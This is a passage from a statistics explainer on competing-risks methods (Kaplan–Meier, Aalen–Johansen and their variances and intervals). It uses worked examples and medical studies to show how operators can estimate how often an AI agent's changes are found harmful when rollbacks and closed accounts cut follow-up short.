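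Kaplan and Meier also warn against averaging product estimates from many very small samples, because the average tends to be biased. If the supplier had a few changes from each of several hundred customers, it should pool the changes before calculating a curve.

### The Aalen–Johansen sum

Clerks can first discover a change's harm on day 30 only if the change reaches that day with neither a discovery nor a rollback. The probability of a first discovery on day 30 is therefore the probability that a change reaches day 30 this way, times the probability that clerks discover its harm that day given that it reached day 30 this way. A change can have its first discovery on only one day, so we can add the probabilities for different days.

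Let rⱼ be the number of rollbacks on day tⱼ, and let G(t) be the estimated share of actions still open at time t, meaning that neither event has happened. G is itself a Kaplan–Meier estimate, with discoveries and rollbacks both counted as events:

G(t) = ∏ (1 − (dⱼ + rⱼ)/nⱼ).

The cumulative incidence of discovery, I(t), is then

I(t) = Σ G(tⱼ₋₁) × dⱼ/nⱼ,

where the sum runs over every tⱼ up to and including t, and G(t₀) = 1 because every action starts open. The fraction dⱼ/nⱼ is the same as before, and estimates the cause-specific hazard of discovery. Replacing dⱼ with rⱼ gives the cumulative incidence of rollback.

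| Day | Open just before | Discoveries / at risk | Added to discovery | Rollbacks / at risk | Added to rollback | Open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10/100 | 10.0% | 30/100 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 60% | 5/50 | 6.0% | 10/50 | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| 60 | 42% | 4/20 | 8.4% | 6/20 | 12.6% | 21.0% |
| Result at day 60 | | | **24.4%** | | **54.6%** | **21.0%** |

The three results add up to 100% because by day 60 every change has had harm discovered, been rolled back or stayed open. Brock, Barnes and colleagues (2011) derive the formula in *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* by dividing each fall in the overall curve among the types of event. On day 30, the open share falls by 18 percentage points, from 60% to 42%. That day had 5 discoveries and 10 rollbacks, so a third of the fall is due to discovery and two-thirds to rollback.

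The sum can also be read as a weighted count of discoveries, where the weight is the number of original changes that each remaining change represents. On day 10 each change represents only itself. After that day's events 60 are open, and when ten of them leave the record on day 20, the other 50 each represent 60/50, or 1.2 changes. By day 60 the 20 changes at risk represent 42 of the original 100, or 2.1 each. The estimated number of discoveries is therefore 10 × 1 + 5 × 1.2 + 4 × 2.1, which is 24.4. In the Kaplan–Meier calculation the weights are 1, 1.8 and 4.05, because the changes still open also represent those that the IT department rolled back.

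The sum uses the open share after day tⱼ₋₁, the previous day with an event of either kind. It is easy to use the share after the previous discovery by mistake, which ignores any rollbacks since then. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, avoid this by calculating the whole curve for any event before the additions for the event of interest. Their data on 305 women treated for breast cancer look more like what an operator might see. A death from breast cancer at 10 months, with 304 women at risk, and another at 16 months, with 302 at risk, each added about 0.3 percentage points to the cumulative incidence.

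Aalen and Johansen gave the general form of the estimator in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (1978). It applies to subjects that move among any finite number of states, at rates that may change over time but do not depend on how a subject reached its current state. For each event day, the estimator uses a matrix of the estimated probabilities of staying in a state or moving to another. On day 10, for example, an open change has a 60% chance of staying open, a 10% chance of discovery and a 30% chance of rollback. Multiplying the matrices for days 10, 30 and 60 gives the bottom row of the table.

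Aalen and Johansen proved that the estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of subjects at risk in each state grows. With one kind of event, their method is the same as Kaplan and Meier's. With more states, it can be used when an account closes before anyone discovers the harm, if the rate of discovery does not depend on how long ago the account closed.

### Events on the same day

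When records give only the date, several events often fall on the same day. Kaplan and Meier treat events dated t as if they happened slightly before t, and losses dated t as if they happened slightly after. An action whose follow-up stops on day 30 therefore still counts as at risk for that day's discoveries. This convention fits a process in which a clerk checks a batch of changes, notes any harm and then closes the file.

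It is less suitable for rollbacks. The cumulative incidence is the same whether the discoveries or the rollbacks came first on a given day. If all 30 rollbacks on day 10 came first, 70% of the changes would still be open and clerks would find harm in 10 of the remaining 70, and 70% × 10/70 is 10%, as before. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate with rollbacks censored depends heavily on the order:

| Assumed order on each day | One minus Kaplan–Meier at day 60 |
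|---|---|
| Discoveries before rollbacks (the convention) | 35.2% |
| Half the rollbacks before the discoveries, half after | 40.0% |
| Rollbacks before discoveries | 46.4% |

Kaplan and Meier recommend the half-and-half compromise when losses are random and cannot affect items that have already had the event. These rollbacks fit those conditions fairly well, since a rollback after a discovery would no longer matter. The gap is so large only because the example puts 46 rollbacks on three days. An operator whose logs record the time of day can avoid most of the problem by using those times.

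Ties also affect some methods for measuring uncertainty, because the usual theory assumes continuous time, in which no two events coincide. *A Discontinuity Adjustment* (2017) adapts one such method, the wild bootstrap, to tied data and applies it to records of men with pneumonia in intensive care.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

The usual variance for the Kaplan–Meier estimate is Greenwood's formula, named after the epidemiologist Major Greenwood, who published it in 1926 for an older kind of life table:

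Var[S(t)] ≈ S(t)² × Σ dⱼ / (nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)).

For the 100 changes, the three terms of the sum are 10/(100 × 90), 5/(50 × 45) and 4/(20 × 16), or 0.0011, 0.0022 and 0.0125. Multiplying their total by 0.648² gives 0.00665, and the square root of this is the standard error, about 8.2 percentage points. It is probably a little too small, because *Small-sample studies on right censored data with discrete failure times* (Wang, 2006) proved that Greenwood's formula underestimates the true variance.

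The cumulative incidence needs a different formula because discoveries and rollbacks both affect it. On day tⱼ each action at risk has three possible outcomes. Give each outcome a score equal to the chance of discovery by time t that it leads to. A discovery scores 1 and a rollback scores 0. An action that stays open scores pⱼ, its estimated chance of a later discovery:

pⱼ = (I(t) − I(tⱼ)) / G(tⱼ).

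With gⱼ = 1 − (dⱼ + rⱼ)/nⱼ as the share that stays open on the day, the average score is mⱼ = dⱼ/nⱼ + gⱼpⱼ, and the variance of the scores is vⱼ = dⱼ/nⱼ + gⱼpⱼ² − mⱼ². The variance of the cumulative incidence is then

Var[I(t)] ≈ Σ G(tⱼ₋₁)² × vⱼ/nⱼ.

| Day | pⱼ | mⱼ | vⱼ | G(tⱼ₋₁)²/nⱼ | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.244 | 0.0750 | 0.0100 | 0.00075 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.0704 | 0.0072 | 0.00051 |
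| 60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.1600 | 0.0088 | 0.00141 |

The contributions add up to 0.00267, which gives a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. Textbooks usually print the formula multiplied out, as the result of the delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a function of several estimates. If there are no competing events, the formula reduces to Greenwood's. Software packages do not all use the same formula, and the choice can matter in small samples. Brock and colleagues cite a comparison of six variance estimators in which the one in the widely used R package cmprsk performed worst for samples of up to 50. A Greenwood-type formula is algebraically equivalent to the best performers.

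Kaplan and Meier suggest converting a variance into an effective sample size, the number of fully followed items that would give the same precision. For a probability F with variance V, this is F(1 − F)/V. The cumulative incidence of discovery is about as precise as a simple percentage from 69 fully followed changes, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is about as precise as one from 34.

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 14.3% to 34.5% for the cumulative incidence. With rarer events, this method can give a lower limit below zero, which a log-log interval avoids. Let σ = s / |(1 − I(t)) × ln(1 − I(t))|, where s is the standard error of I(t). The log-log limits for I(t) are then 1 − (1 − I(t))^exp(±1.96σ). *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* also uses 1 − I(t), because rare events would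 otherwise put very small numbers in the denominator.

| Estimate at day 60 | Value | Standard error | 95% log-log interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence of discovery | 24.4% | 5.2 points | 15.9% to 36.3% |
| Cumulative incidence of rollback | 54.6% | 6.0 points | 43.4% to 66.5% |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, rollbacks censored | 35.2% | 8.2 points | 21.8% to 53.5% |

The two estimates measure different quantities from the same data, so more data would narrow both intervals without bringing the estimates together. The overlap between the first and last intervals therefore does not show that the estimates agree. All these formulas also assume that the changes are independent. If one faulty rule caused several of the discoveries, the intervals are too narrow.

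Each interval applies to a single day chosen in advance. When 95% limits are drawn around the whole curve, they often don't contain the true curve everywhere. In a simulation in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, with 200 subjects and 1,000 repetitions, the limits contained the whole true curve over the chosen period only 38.8% of the time. To make a claim about the whole curve, an operator needs a simultaneous confidence band, which is wider.

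### Intervals for very few discoveries

Harmful actions are usually much rarer than in the example. Suppose the supplier follows 1,000 changes for 60 days, with no censoring, and discovers harm from two. The cumulative incidence is 0.2%, and the simple interval runs from −0.1% to 0.5%. Because nothing was censored, the cumulative incidence is an ordinary proportion, even if some changes were rolled back. The supplier can therefore use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions, which runs from 0.02% to 0.72%.

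With no discoveries at all, Greenwood's formula gives a variance of zero, as if the supplier were certain that the probability is zero. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends an exact binomial interval in this case, with an upper limit of

1 − 0.025^(1/N′),

where N′ is the effective sample size. The paper uses a simpler definition than Kaplan and Meier's: the number still at risk after time t, divided by the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Suppose that none of 1,000 changes had a discovery or rollback, but only 600 were still under follow-up at day 60. Then N′ is 600 and the upper limit is 0.61%. If the supplier had followed all 1,000 to day 60, the limit would be 0.37%. For small proportions above zero, the paper recommends Wilson's method, which also works with an effective sample size.

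Another option for censored data is the beta product confidence procedure, published in 2013 by the statistician Michael Fay and colleagues. According to the R-pkgs mailing-list announcement *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, the lower limits of earlier methods can have much higher error rates than advertised, especially at the right-hand end of a curve with few events. Without censoring, the new procedure gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Midterm survival of imaging-assisted robotic lung segmentectomy for non-small-cell lung cancer*, which used the procedure for a group of surgical patients, notes that it remains valid with zero events and matches Greenwood's method in large samples. The package's manual, *Beta Product Confidence Procedure for Right Censored Data* (Fay, 2022), also describes a "mid-p" version, which comes closer to 95% coverage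 on average but does not guarantee it.

The procedure is designed for Kaplan–Meier curves, so the data must be recoded before it can be used for a cumulative incidence. Harm from a change can't be discovered after the change is rolled back, so the time to discovery is in effect infinite. If the supplier knows when follow-up of each change would have ended without a rollback, it can keep rolled-back changes in the data as undiscovered until that date. An ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation on the recoded data then estimates the cumulative incidence. Brock and colleagues prove that the two estimates are identical when every subject has the same planned follow-up. The recoding does not work if customers or the IT department can end follow-up at unpredictable times, because nobody knows when follow-up of a rolled-back change would have stopped.

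### The end of the curve

Late in follow-up, a few actions can change the estimates substantially. On day 10, replacing one change that stayed open with a discovery would raise both estimates of discovery for that day by 1 percentage point. On day 60, with 20 changes at risk, the same replacement would raise the cumulative incidence by 2.1 points and one minus Kaplan–Meier by 4.05 points. The events of day 60 account for 53% of the variance of the cumulative incidence and 79% of the sum in Greenwood's formula, although only 4 of the 19 discoveries happened that day.

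Suppose that nine of the ten remaining changes leave the record on day 90, but the supplier keeps following the tenth and discovers harm from it on day 120. The Kaplan–Meier factor for that day is 0/1, so the estimated probability of discovery jumps from 35.2% to 100%. The cumulative incidence rises from 24.4% to 45.4%, because that single change represents all of the 21% still open. Neither jump is a sensible basis for a decision, so an operator should print the number at risk below the graph and end the curve while a reasonable number of changes are still at risk. Choosing that cut-off before looking at the results prevents the operator from picking a convenient one.

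If all ten leave the record on day 90, as in the original table, there are no data about later days. Kaplan and Meier treat the curve as undefined beyond that point, where the share without a discovery could be anything from zero to its last value. For the 100 changes, the net probability of discovery by a later day could be anywhere from 35.2% to 100%, and the cumulative incidence anywhere from 24.4% to 45.4%. A program may still print a single number. For some kinds of interval, Fay's package can keep the last survival value, halve it or drop it to zero, which would give a net probability of discovery of 35.2%, 67.6% or 100%.

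The average time to discovery is unavailable for the same reason, and it is infinite if many actions never have a discovery. For such cases, Kaplan and Meier cite Irwin's earlier suggestion to use an average limited to a chosen period, which is the area under the curve over that period. For the open share over 60 days, the area is 10 × 1 + 20 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.42, or 34.6. On average, a change spends an estimated 34.6 of its first 60 days in place without a discovery. This average hardly depends on the end of the curve, but it doesn't distinguish changes that did harm from those that did none.

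### Software

The survival package in R calculates both estimates, as do lifelines and scikit-survival in Python. R also has more specialised packages, cmprsk for competing events and etm for models with several states. *Empirical Transition Matrix of Multi-State Models* describes etm, which implements the general Aalen–Johansen estimator. The analyst supplies a time for each action and a code for how its follow-up ended, typically 0 for censoring, 1 for discovery and 2 for rollback.

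An analyst can easily get the wrong estimate by accident. In scikit-survival's *Analysis of Competing Risks*, a tutorial that uses data from 35 bone marrow transplant patients, the input to the Kaplan–Meier function shows only whether each patient had the event of interest, so the function treats every competing event as censoring, without any warning. The cumulative incidence function receives the full event code. An analyst can test a new script on the 100 changes, where the correct output at day 60 is 24.4% for discovery and 54.6% for rollback.

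Both estimators give one curve for a whole group of actions. Newer methods can predict a separate curve for each case from its characteristics, such as the size of a change or the type of record. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (Shen and Chen, 2025) uses a neural network to group similar patients, then calculates an Aalen–Johansen curve for each group. *The Loss or the Architecture* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) benchmarks such methods and compares them all with the plain 1978 Aalen–Johansen estimator. An operator with 19 discoveries has too few to train a neural network, but could calculate separate curves for two or three large groups, such as payments and record changes, though the intervals would be wider.

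## Why does treating rollbacks as censoring overstate harm?

For the supplier's 100 changes, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of discovery by day 60 is 35.2%, while the cumulative incidence is 24.4%. The difference of 10.8 percentage points represents about 11 discoveries that clerks did not make, and could not have made once the IT department had removed the traces. An operator who reports 35.2% as the share of changes whose harm is discovered by day 60 overstates that share by 44%.

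### Where the extra 10.8 points come from

Each of the 100 changes starts with a weight of 1. Whenever follow-up of a change stops without a discovery, the Kaplan–Meier calculation divides that change's weight equally among the changes still under follow-up. Statisticians call this redistribution to the right, because later times are further right on a graph. Gooley, Leisenring and colleagues (1999) used the idea in *Estimation of failure probabilities in the presence of competing risks* to explain how the two estimators differ.

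Passing on a change's weight makes sense when follow-up ended only because the supplier closed its data, since clerks could still discover harm from that change. After a rollback that leaves no trace, clerks can no longer discover harm from the change. The Aalen–Johansen estimator therefore leaves the weight with the rolled-back change, which still counts among the original 100 as a change without a discovery. The Kaplan–Meier calculation passes the weight on, as if clerks could still find the harm.

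The 30 changes rolled back on day 10 pass their weight to the 60 changes still open after that day's events, so each of the 60 receives an extra 0.5. On day 30 clerks discover harm from 5 of the 50 changes at risk, or 10%, so 10% of the transferred weight, or 3 of the 30 units, also counts as discovered. The other 27 units stay with changes that have no discovery, and weight moves on again whenever follow-up of one of those changes stops. On day 60 clerks discover harm from 4 of the 20 changes at risk, so 20% of the 27 units, or 5.4, also counts as discovered. In total, the calculation counts 8.4 discoveries from 30 changes that nobody could investigate after day 10.

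The rest comes from the ten rollbacks on day 30. Because of the ordinary censoring on day 20, each of those ten changes represents 1.2 of the original 100. Treating them as censored therefore shifts the weight of 12 changes to those still being followed, and 20% of that weight, or 2.4 changes, counts as discovered on day 60. The six rollbacks on day 60 add nothing by that day, because no discovery comes after them.

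| Weight counted as discovered | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalen–Johansen | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Added by the 30 rollbacks of day 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Added by the 10 rollbacks of day 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 10.0 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 35.2 |

The same error occurs without ordinary censoring. Allignol, Beyersmann and Schmoor (2016), in *Statistical issues in the analysis of adverse events in time-to-event data*, use a cancer trial in which researchers knew what had happened to all 200 patients for two years. In that time, 54 patients had a side effect and 48 died without one, so the probability of a side effect within two years is 54 out of 200, or 27%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is also exactly 27%, but the Kaplan–Meier curve ends clearly above that when deaths are treated as censoring.

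### Why the Kaplan–Meier figure is never the lower one

Let λ(u) be the cause-specific hazard of discovery at time u, and ρ(u) that of rollback. The probability that a change has had neither event by time u is G(u) = S(u) × R(u), where

S(u) = exp(−∫λ(v)dv) and R(u) = exp(−∫ρ(v)dv),

with both integrals running from 0 to u. S is the curve that the Kaplan–Meier calculation estimates when it censors rollbacks. Borrebach (2013), in *Comparisons between the Kaplan-Meier complement and the cumulative incidence for survival prediction*, a master's thesis, writes both probabilities of an event as integrals of the same kind. For discovery by time t, they are

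1 − S(t) = ∫ λ(u) S(u) du

I(t) = ∫ λ(u) S(u) R(u) du,

where the integrals run from 0 to t. The only difference is the factor R(u). Since R(u) is never greater than 1, the second integrand is never greater than the first at any time, and neither is its integral. Subtracting one from the other gives the size of the gap:

∫ λ(u) S(u) [1 − R(u)] du.

The gap is zero only if no discovery can follow the first rollbacks. Otherwise the Kaplan–Meier figure is higher.

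The same inequality holds for estimates from data. On each day, the Kaplan–Meier factor 1 − dⱼ/nⱼ is at least as large as the factor for staying open, 1 − (dⱼ + rⱼ)/nⱼ. For the 100 changes, the Kaplan–Meier calculation multiplies the day-30 hazard of 5/50 by 90%, while the cumulative incidence calculation multiplies it by 60%, the share of changes that were really open. On day 60, the Kaplan–Meier calculation multiplies 4/20 by 81% instead of 42%. The gap is (0.90 − 0.60) × 5/50 + (0.81 − 0.42) × 4/20, or 10.8 points again. This arithmetic holds whether or not rollbacks depend on harm.

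The hazards, 5/50 and 4/20, are the same in both calculations. An analyst may therefore censor rollbacks when estimating the cause-specific hazard of discovery. Allignol and colleagues call this a practical trick that does not require independence. The mistake is to then turn the hazards of discovery into a probability without using the hazard of rollback.

The probabilities of discovery, rollback and staying open must add up to 100%, so adding them can expose the mistake. If the supplier also calculates a Kaplan–Meier figure for rollback, treating discoveries as censoring, it gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 60.8%. Adding the 35.2% for discovery and the 21.0% still open gives 117%.

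In real data, the error in the total can be much larger. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, followed 383 patients in Lille whose time on this form of dialysis could end in death, a move to haemodialysis or a kidney transplant.

| Outcome within five years | Kaplan–Meier | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death on peritoneal dialysis | 50% | 30% |
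| Move to haemodialysis | 59% | 32% |
| Kidney transplant | 39% | 26% |
| None of these | 12% | 12% |
| Total | 160% | 100% |

The first three Kaplan–Meier figures add up to 148%, although each patient could have only one of these events first. The sum can exceed 100% because each figure describes a different imaginary clinic, where the other two outcomes never happen.

### Faster and earlier rollbacks widen the gap

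If both hazards are constant, the cumulative incidence has a simple formula, which Allignol and colleagues give for side effects and death:

I(t) = λ/(λ + ρ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + ρ)t)).

The first factor is the share of all events that are discoveries, and the second is the probability of an event of either kind. The corresponding Kaplan–Meier figure, 1 − exp(−λt), does not depend on ρ. Suppose it is 1% by day 60, which is closer to what an operator might see than the rates in the 100-change example.

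| Share of changes rolled back by day 60 | Kaplan–Meier figure | Cumulative incidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00% | 0.95% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.00% | 0.84% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.00% | 0.72% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.39% | 2.6 |

When discoveries are this rare, the ratio is very close to ρt/(1 − exp(−ρt)), which depends only on rollbacks. If the rates are fairly steady, an operator who knows how often people roll back the agent's work can therefore predict the error before any harm is discovered. A coding agent whose users discard half of its edits within two months would be in the third row.

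How much censoring overstates harm depends on when rollbacks happen as well as how often. Suppose the IT department rolls back half of all changes on a single day, and discoveries would otherwise be spread evenly over the 60 days, again reaching 1%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which treats rollbacks as censoring, is 1% whichever day that is. The cumulative incidence is lower the earlier the rollbacks come, because they remove half of the discoveries that would have followed. It is 0.55% if they come on day 6, 0.75% on day 30 and 0.95% on day 54.

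Borrebach found the same pattern in simulations based on breast cancer, with 5,000 data sets for each of 24 combinations of rates and sample sizes. With 1,000 patients and an event rate of 1.5% a year, the median Kaplan–Meier figure after ten years was 13.9% whatever the competing rate. The median cumulative incidence was 12.9% when competing events also had a rate of 1.5% a year, 11.0% at 5% a year and 8.9% at 10% a year. When the competing rate was 5% a year, Kaplan–Meier overstated incidence by 5% after two years, 13% after five and 26% after ten. Doubling the rate of ordinary censoring hardly changed the overstatement.

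Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that the gap divided by the net probability is the probability that a competing event comes first, among subjects who would otherwise have had the event of interest by time t. For the 100 changes, this is 10.8/35.2, or 31%. If the rollbacks are independent of discovery, so that 35.2% is a fair estimate of the net probability, the IT department rolled back 31% of the changes whose harm clerks would otherwise have discovered by day 60.

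The overstatement is therefore larger for groups with more competing events, which is the main concern of Jeanselme and colleagues. If the supplier restores its customer table every few weeks but almost never restores its price list, a Kaplan–Meier calculation will exaggerate discoveries in the customer table much more than in the price list. A manager could then send clerks to the wrong table. A more flexible prediction model would have the same fault if its input still coded rollbacks as censoring.

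### How large has the error been in medicine?

The broadest evidence comes from *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2017), a meta-analysis of medical studies that estimated cumulative incidence both with Kaplan–Meier, which censors competing events, and with a method that accounts for them. In the 55 of 77 eligible studies with enough data to combine, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was on average 1.41 times the other (95% interval 1.36 to 1.47). The ratio was 2.36 in studies with many competing events for each event of interest, and 2.60 in studies of liver disease. Researchers are probably more likely to calculate both estimates when they expect them to differ, so the average may be too high for a typical study.

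The mistake is also common. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 100 publications, nearly half of which used the Kaplan–Meier estimator despite competing events. A third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%. *Bias by censoring for competing events in survival analysis* (Coemans, Verbeke and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice as common in medical studies.

The closest medical parallel to harm from agents' actions is SAVVY, a project on side effects in randomised trials, which also deals with harm among subjects followed for different lengths of time. We mentioned it earlier for its wide definition of competing events. Its 17 trials, 12 of them in cancer, came from nine drug companies and an academic trial centre, and each trial had between 200 and 7,171 patients. To avoid sharing patients' records, each organisation ran the same programs on its own data and sent back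 only summaries. Stegherr and colleagues then divided each estimate of a side effect's probability by the Aalen–Johansen estimate for the same patients, and averaged the ratios.

One of the methods they tested was the incidence density, the number of events divided by the total time at risk. In the 100-change example, clerks made 19 discoveries by day 60 and the changes spent a total of 2,925 days at risk, so the density is 0.0065 discoveries a day. To turn this into a probability of discovery by day 60, the analyst assumes a constant hazard and calculates 1 − exp(−0.0065 × 60), or 32.3%. This calculation ignores rollbacks. The earlier constant-rate formula, which also includes the density of rollbacks (46 in 2,925 days), gives 21.5%.

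| Method | The 100 changes, day 60 | Ratio to Aalen–Johansen | Average ratio in SAVVY (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 19.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 (0.97–0.98) |
| Kaplan–Meier | 35.2% | 1.44 | 1.21 (1.18–1.25) |
| Incidence density, competing events ignored | 32.3% | 1.32 | 2.10 (1.99–2.21) |
| Incidence density, competing events included | 21.5% | 0.88 | 1.13 (1.11–1.15) |
| Aalen–Johansen | 24.4% | 1 | 1 |

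The crudest method, the raw proportion, came closest in the trials. It handles competing events correctly, because patients who have one stay in the denominator and never count as having the side effect. Ignoring censoring mattered little here because, on average, a competing event ended follow-up for 53% of patients and censoring for only 32%, and censoring in cancer trials tends to come late. The raw proportion did badly where censoring was heavier. For one side effect, with 63% of 752 patients censored, it was 5.9%, while the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 10.9%.

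If an agent has been running for a year and its users roll back most of its work within days, the raw proportion of changes found harmful within 60 days will probably be nearly right, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate much too high. If the supplier introduced the agent last month, most of its changes have had little follow-up, and the raw proportion will be too low. The Aalen–Johansen estimator handles both cases, so there is little reason to use either of the others.

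Some errors are much larger than the averages. Of 274 patients in one trial, only three had a particular side effect, while 17 died without it and 180 had some other competing event. The raw proportion was 1.1%, the Aalen–Johansen estimate 3.7% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate 20.8%. Each of the three patients represented on average about 3 of the original 274 in the Aalen–Johansen calculation and 19 in the Kaplan–Meier one, because most of the others had already passed on their weight. With so few events, the ratio of the Kaplan–Meier estimate to the Aalen–Johansen estimate, 5.6, is very uncertain (95% interval 1.8 to 17). But agents' operators should expect similar data, with few discoveries and many rollbacks.

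Errors of this size can change decisions. European drug labels call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and "very common" if it affects 10% or more. Using the Kaplan–Meier figure moved 16 of the 186 side effects into a higher category, 14 of them from common to very common. Similarly, if an operator suspends an agent when more than 1% of its changes prove harmful, treating rollbacks as censoring could push the estimate above 1% when the true figure is below it.

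The organisations chose which trials to supply, and most were in cancer, so the averages may not hold elsewhere. The comparison also uses an estimate as its standard, because the true probabilities in real trials are unknown. Stegherr's team ran a separate simulation study, where the true probabilities are known. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report in their summary of the project that the Kaplan–Meier estimate in that study was up to four times too high at the end of follow-up. They also examined six drug-safety guidelines and found that none considered competing events, although several suggested Kaplan–Meier methods for unequal follow-up. Anyone who adapts such a guideline for AI agents could easily repeat the mistake.

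### When the Kaplan–Meier figure is the right one

The Kaplan–Meier figure can be defended because some readers want to know the net probability, which is the chance of discovery if there were no rollbacks. In Borrebach's simulations, it estimated this probability well. It stayed at 13.9% as competing events became more frequent, because those events were unrelated to the event of interest.

Geskus (2023), in *Competing risks, when and how to incorporate them in the analysis*, uses the example of hospital patients who can catch a staphylococcus infection on the ward until they are discharged. Of 146 patients, 40 become infected within six weeks and 47 go home uninfected. A manager planning for the number of infections needs the cumulative incidence, which is 40 out of 146, or 27.4%. A researcher who asks how dangerous the ward is may want to know what share would be infected if everyone stayed,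 and treating discharges as censoring gives an estimate of 33.4%. Geskus notes that two hospitals can even rank differently on the two measures.

Like a rollback, discharge is a decision that people could make differently. Geskus uses two tests of whether the net probability is a realistic quantity. The first is whether anyone could prevent the competing event. The second is whether the net probability can be estimated from the data, which depends on whether censoring by the competing event is independent. A supplier that wants to compare how well two teams of clerks find harm, apart from how often the IT department restores old tables, has a good reason to want the net probability, but to estimate it, the supplier still needs censoring by those restorations to be independent.

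Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call the net probability the "risk under elimination of competing events", and set out three conditions for estimating it:

- **Exchangeability.** Among changes with the same recorded history, those that the IT department rolls back must have had the same later chance of discovery as those it leaves in place. An ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation uses no history at all, so it needs this to hold for all changes together.
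- **Positivity.** Every kind of change that is still open must have some chance of staying in place. A job that restores a certain table every night would break this condition, just as a fixed expiry date for logs does.
- **Consistency.** "No rollbacks" must refer to a definite arrangement, and the changes left in place must have gone as they would under it. This fails if clerks check less carefully because they rely on rollbacks to repair mistakes, and would check more if the rollbacks stopped.

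The data cannot confirm the first condition, just as they cannot confirm independent censoring in general. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence "untestable and unjustifiable" for competing outcomes such as relapse and death from treatment. Randomly assigning patients to treatments does not help, because chance and doctors' decisions still determine the competing events. An agent's operator may be able to avoid this problem for low-risk changes by exempting a random sample of them from routine rollbacks and following that sample separately. The operator could then use discoveries in the sample to estimate the net probability for such changes without assuming anything about the rest.

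Beuscart and colleagues tested the defence with simulated data, and it failed. They created two virtual dialysis centres with the same patients and the same dates of death, but only the second offered transplants. If censoring the transplants gave the net probability, the two Kaplan–Meier curves for death would have matched. Instead, the second centre appeared to have more deaths, and the gap after ten years grew from 1.5% to 18% as the share of patients on the waiting list rose from 5% to 50%. Transplants went mainly to younger and healthier patients, as they do in real clinics, and the Kaplan–Meier calculation then shifted those patients' weight to the sicker patients who remained.

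The supplier would make the same error if the IT department mostly restored simple tables in which the agent seldom goes wrong. The Kaplan–Meier figure would then overstate even the net probability. If people tend to roll back harmful changes, the figure would instead understate that probability.

Treating rollbacks as censoring gives rolled-back changes the discovery rate of the remaining ones, and clerks may find only a small part of the harm in those. The higher figure therefore doesn't measure the harm that nobody found in rolled-back changes, and that harm is not a reason to consider the figure safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 40 did harm, 12 led to a discovery, and 17 would have done so without rollbacks. An operator who replaced 12 with 17 would still be missing more than half of the harmful changes.

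An operator with good reason to publish a Kaplan–Meier figure should label it "if nothing had been rolled back" and print the cumulative incidence next to it. Sometimes the two will hardly differ. In a bladder cancer study that Geskus describes, the two estimates of relapse were almost the same for both men and women, so deaths from other causes could not explain why the sexes had different relapse rates.

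## When does ended follow-up make harm look smaller than it is?

Treating rollbacks as censoring makes the expected number of discoveries too high. Closed accounts can instead lead to an underestimate of harm, because an analyst can easily count the harm left in them as zero.

Suppose the supplier's agent takes 1,000 actions, each in a different customer's account, and 100 of them do harm. On day 10, 150 customers close their accounts. The supplier keeps their records but stops checking them. On day 30, clerks check every open account and find all the harm there. They would also have found any harm in the closed accounts if they had checked those. The true share of harmful actions is 10%, regardless of which customers left.

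| | Closure unrelated to harm | Harmed customers likelier to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed on day 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful actions in closed accounts | 15 | 60 |
| Harmful actions found on day 30 | 85 | 40 |
| Actions still under follow-up on day 30 | 850 | 850 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, closures censored | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Cumulative incidence, closures as competing events | 8.5% | 4.0% |
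| True share of harmful actions | 10.0% | 10.0% |

### Reading the cumulative incidence as residual harm

When account closure is unrelated to harm, the Kaplan–Meier calculation correctly estimates the agent's residual harm. The cumulative incidence correctly gives the share of actions from which the supplier found harm, 8.5%, but it understates the agent's residual harm because it leaves out the 15 harmful actions in closed accounts.

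The shortfall is the true share multiplied by the share of accounts that closed, or 10% × 15% = 1.5 percentage points. If half the customers had left, the cumulative incidence would have been 5%. An operator who used this figure as a safety measure could therefore look safer just because customers had left.

Medical analysts sometimes treat loss of contact as a competing event. A chapter of university lecture notes on competing risks examines when HIV patients interrupt their treatment, and counts death and loss of contact as one competing event. A patient who stops visiting the clinic can still interrupt treatment, and may well have done so already. In the notes' data, men had a 21% higher hazard of the combined event than women. According to a footnote, this difference disappeared in a later analysis, after researchers had found out which of the missing patients were alive.

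### When harmed customers are likelier to leave

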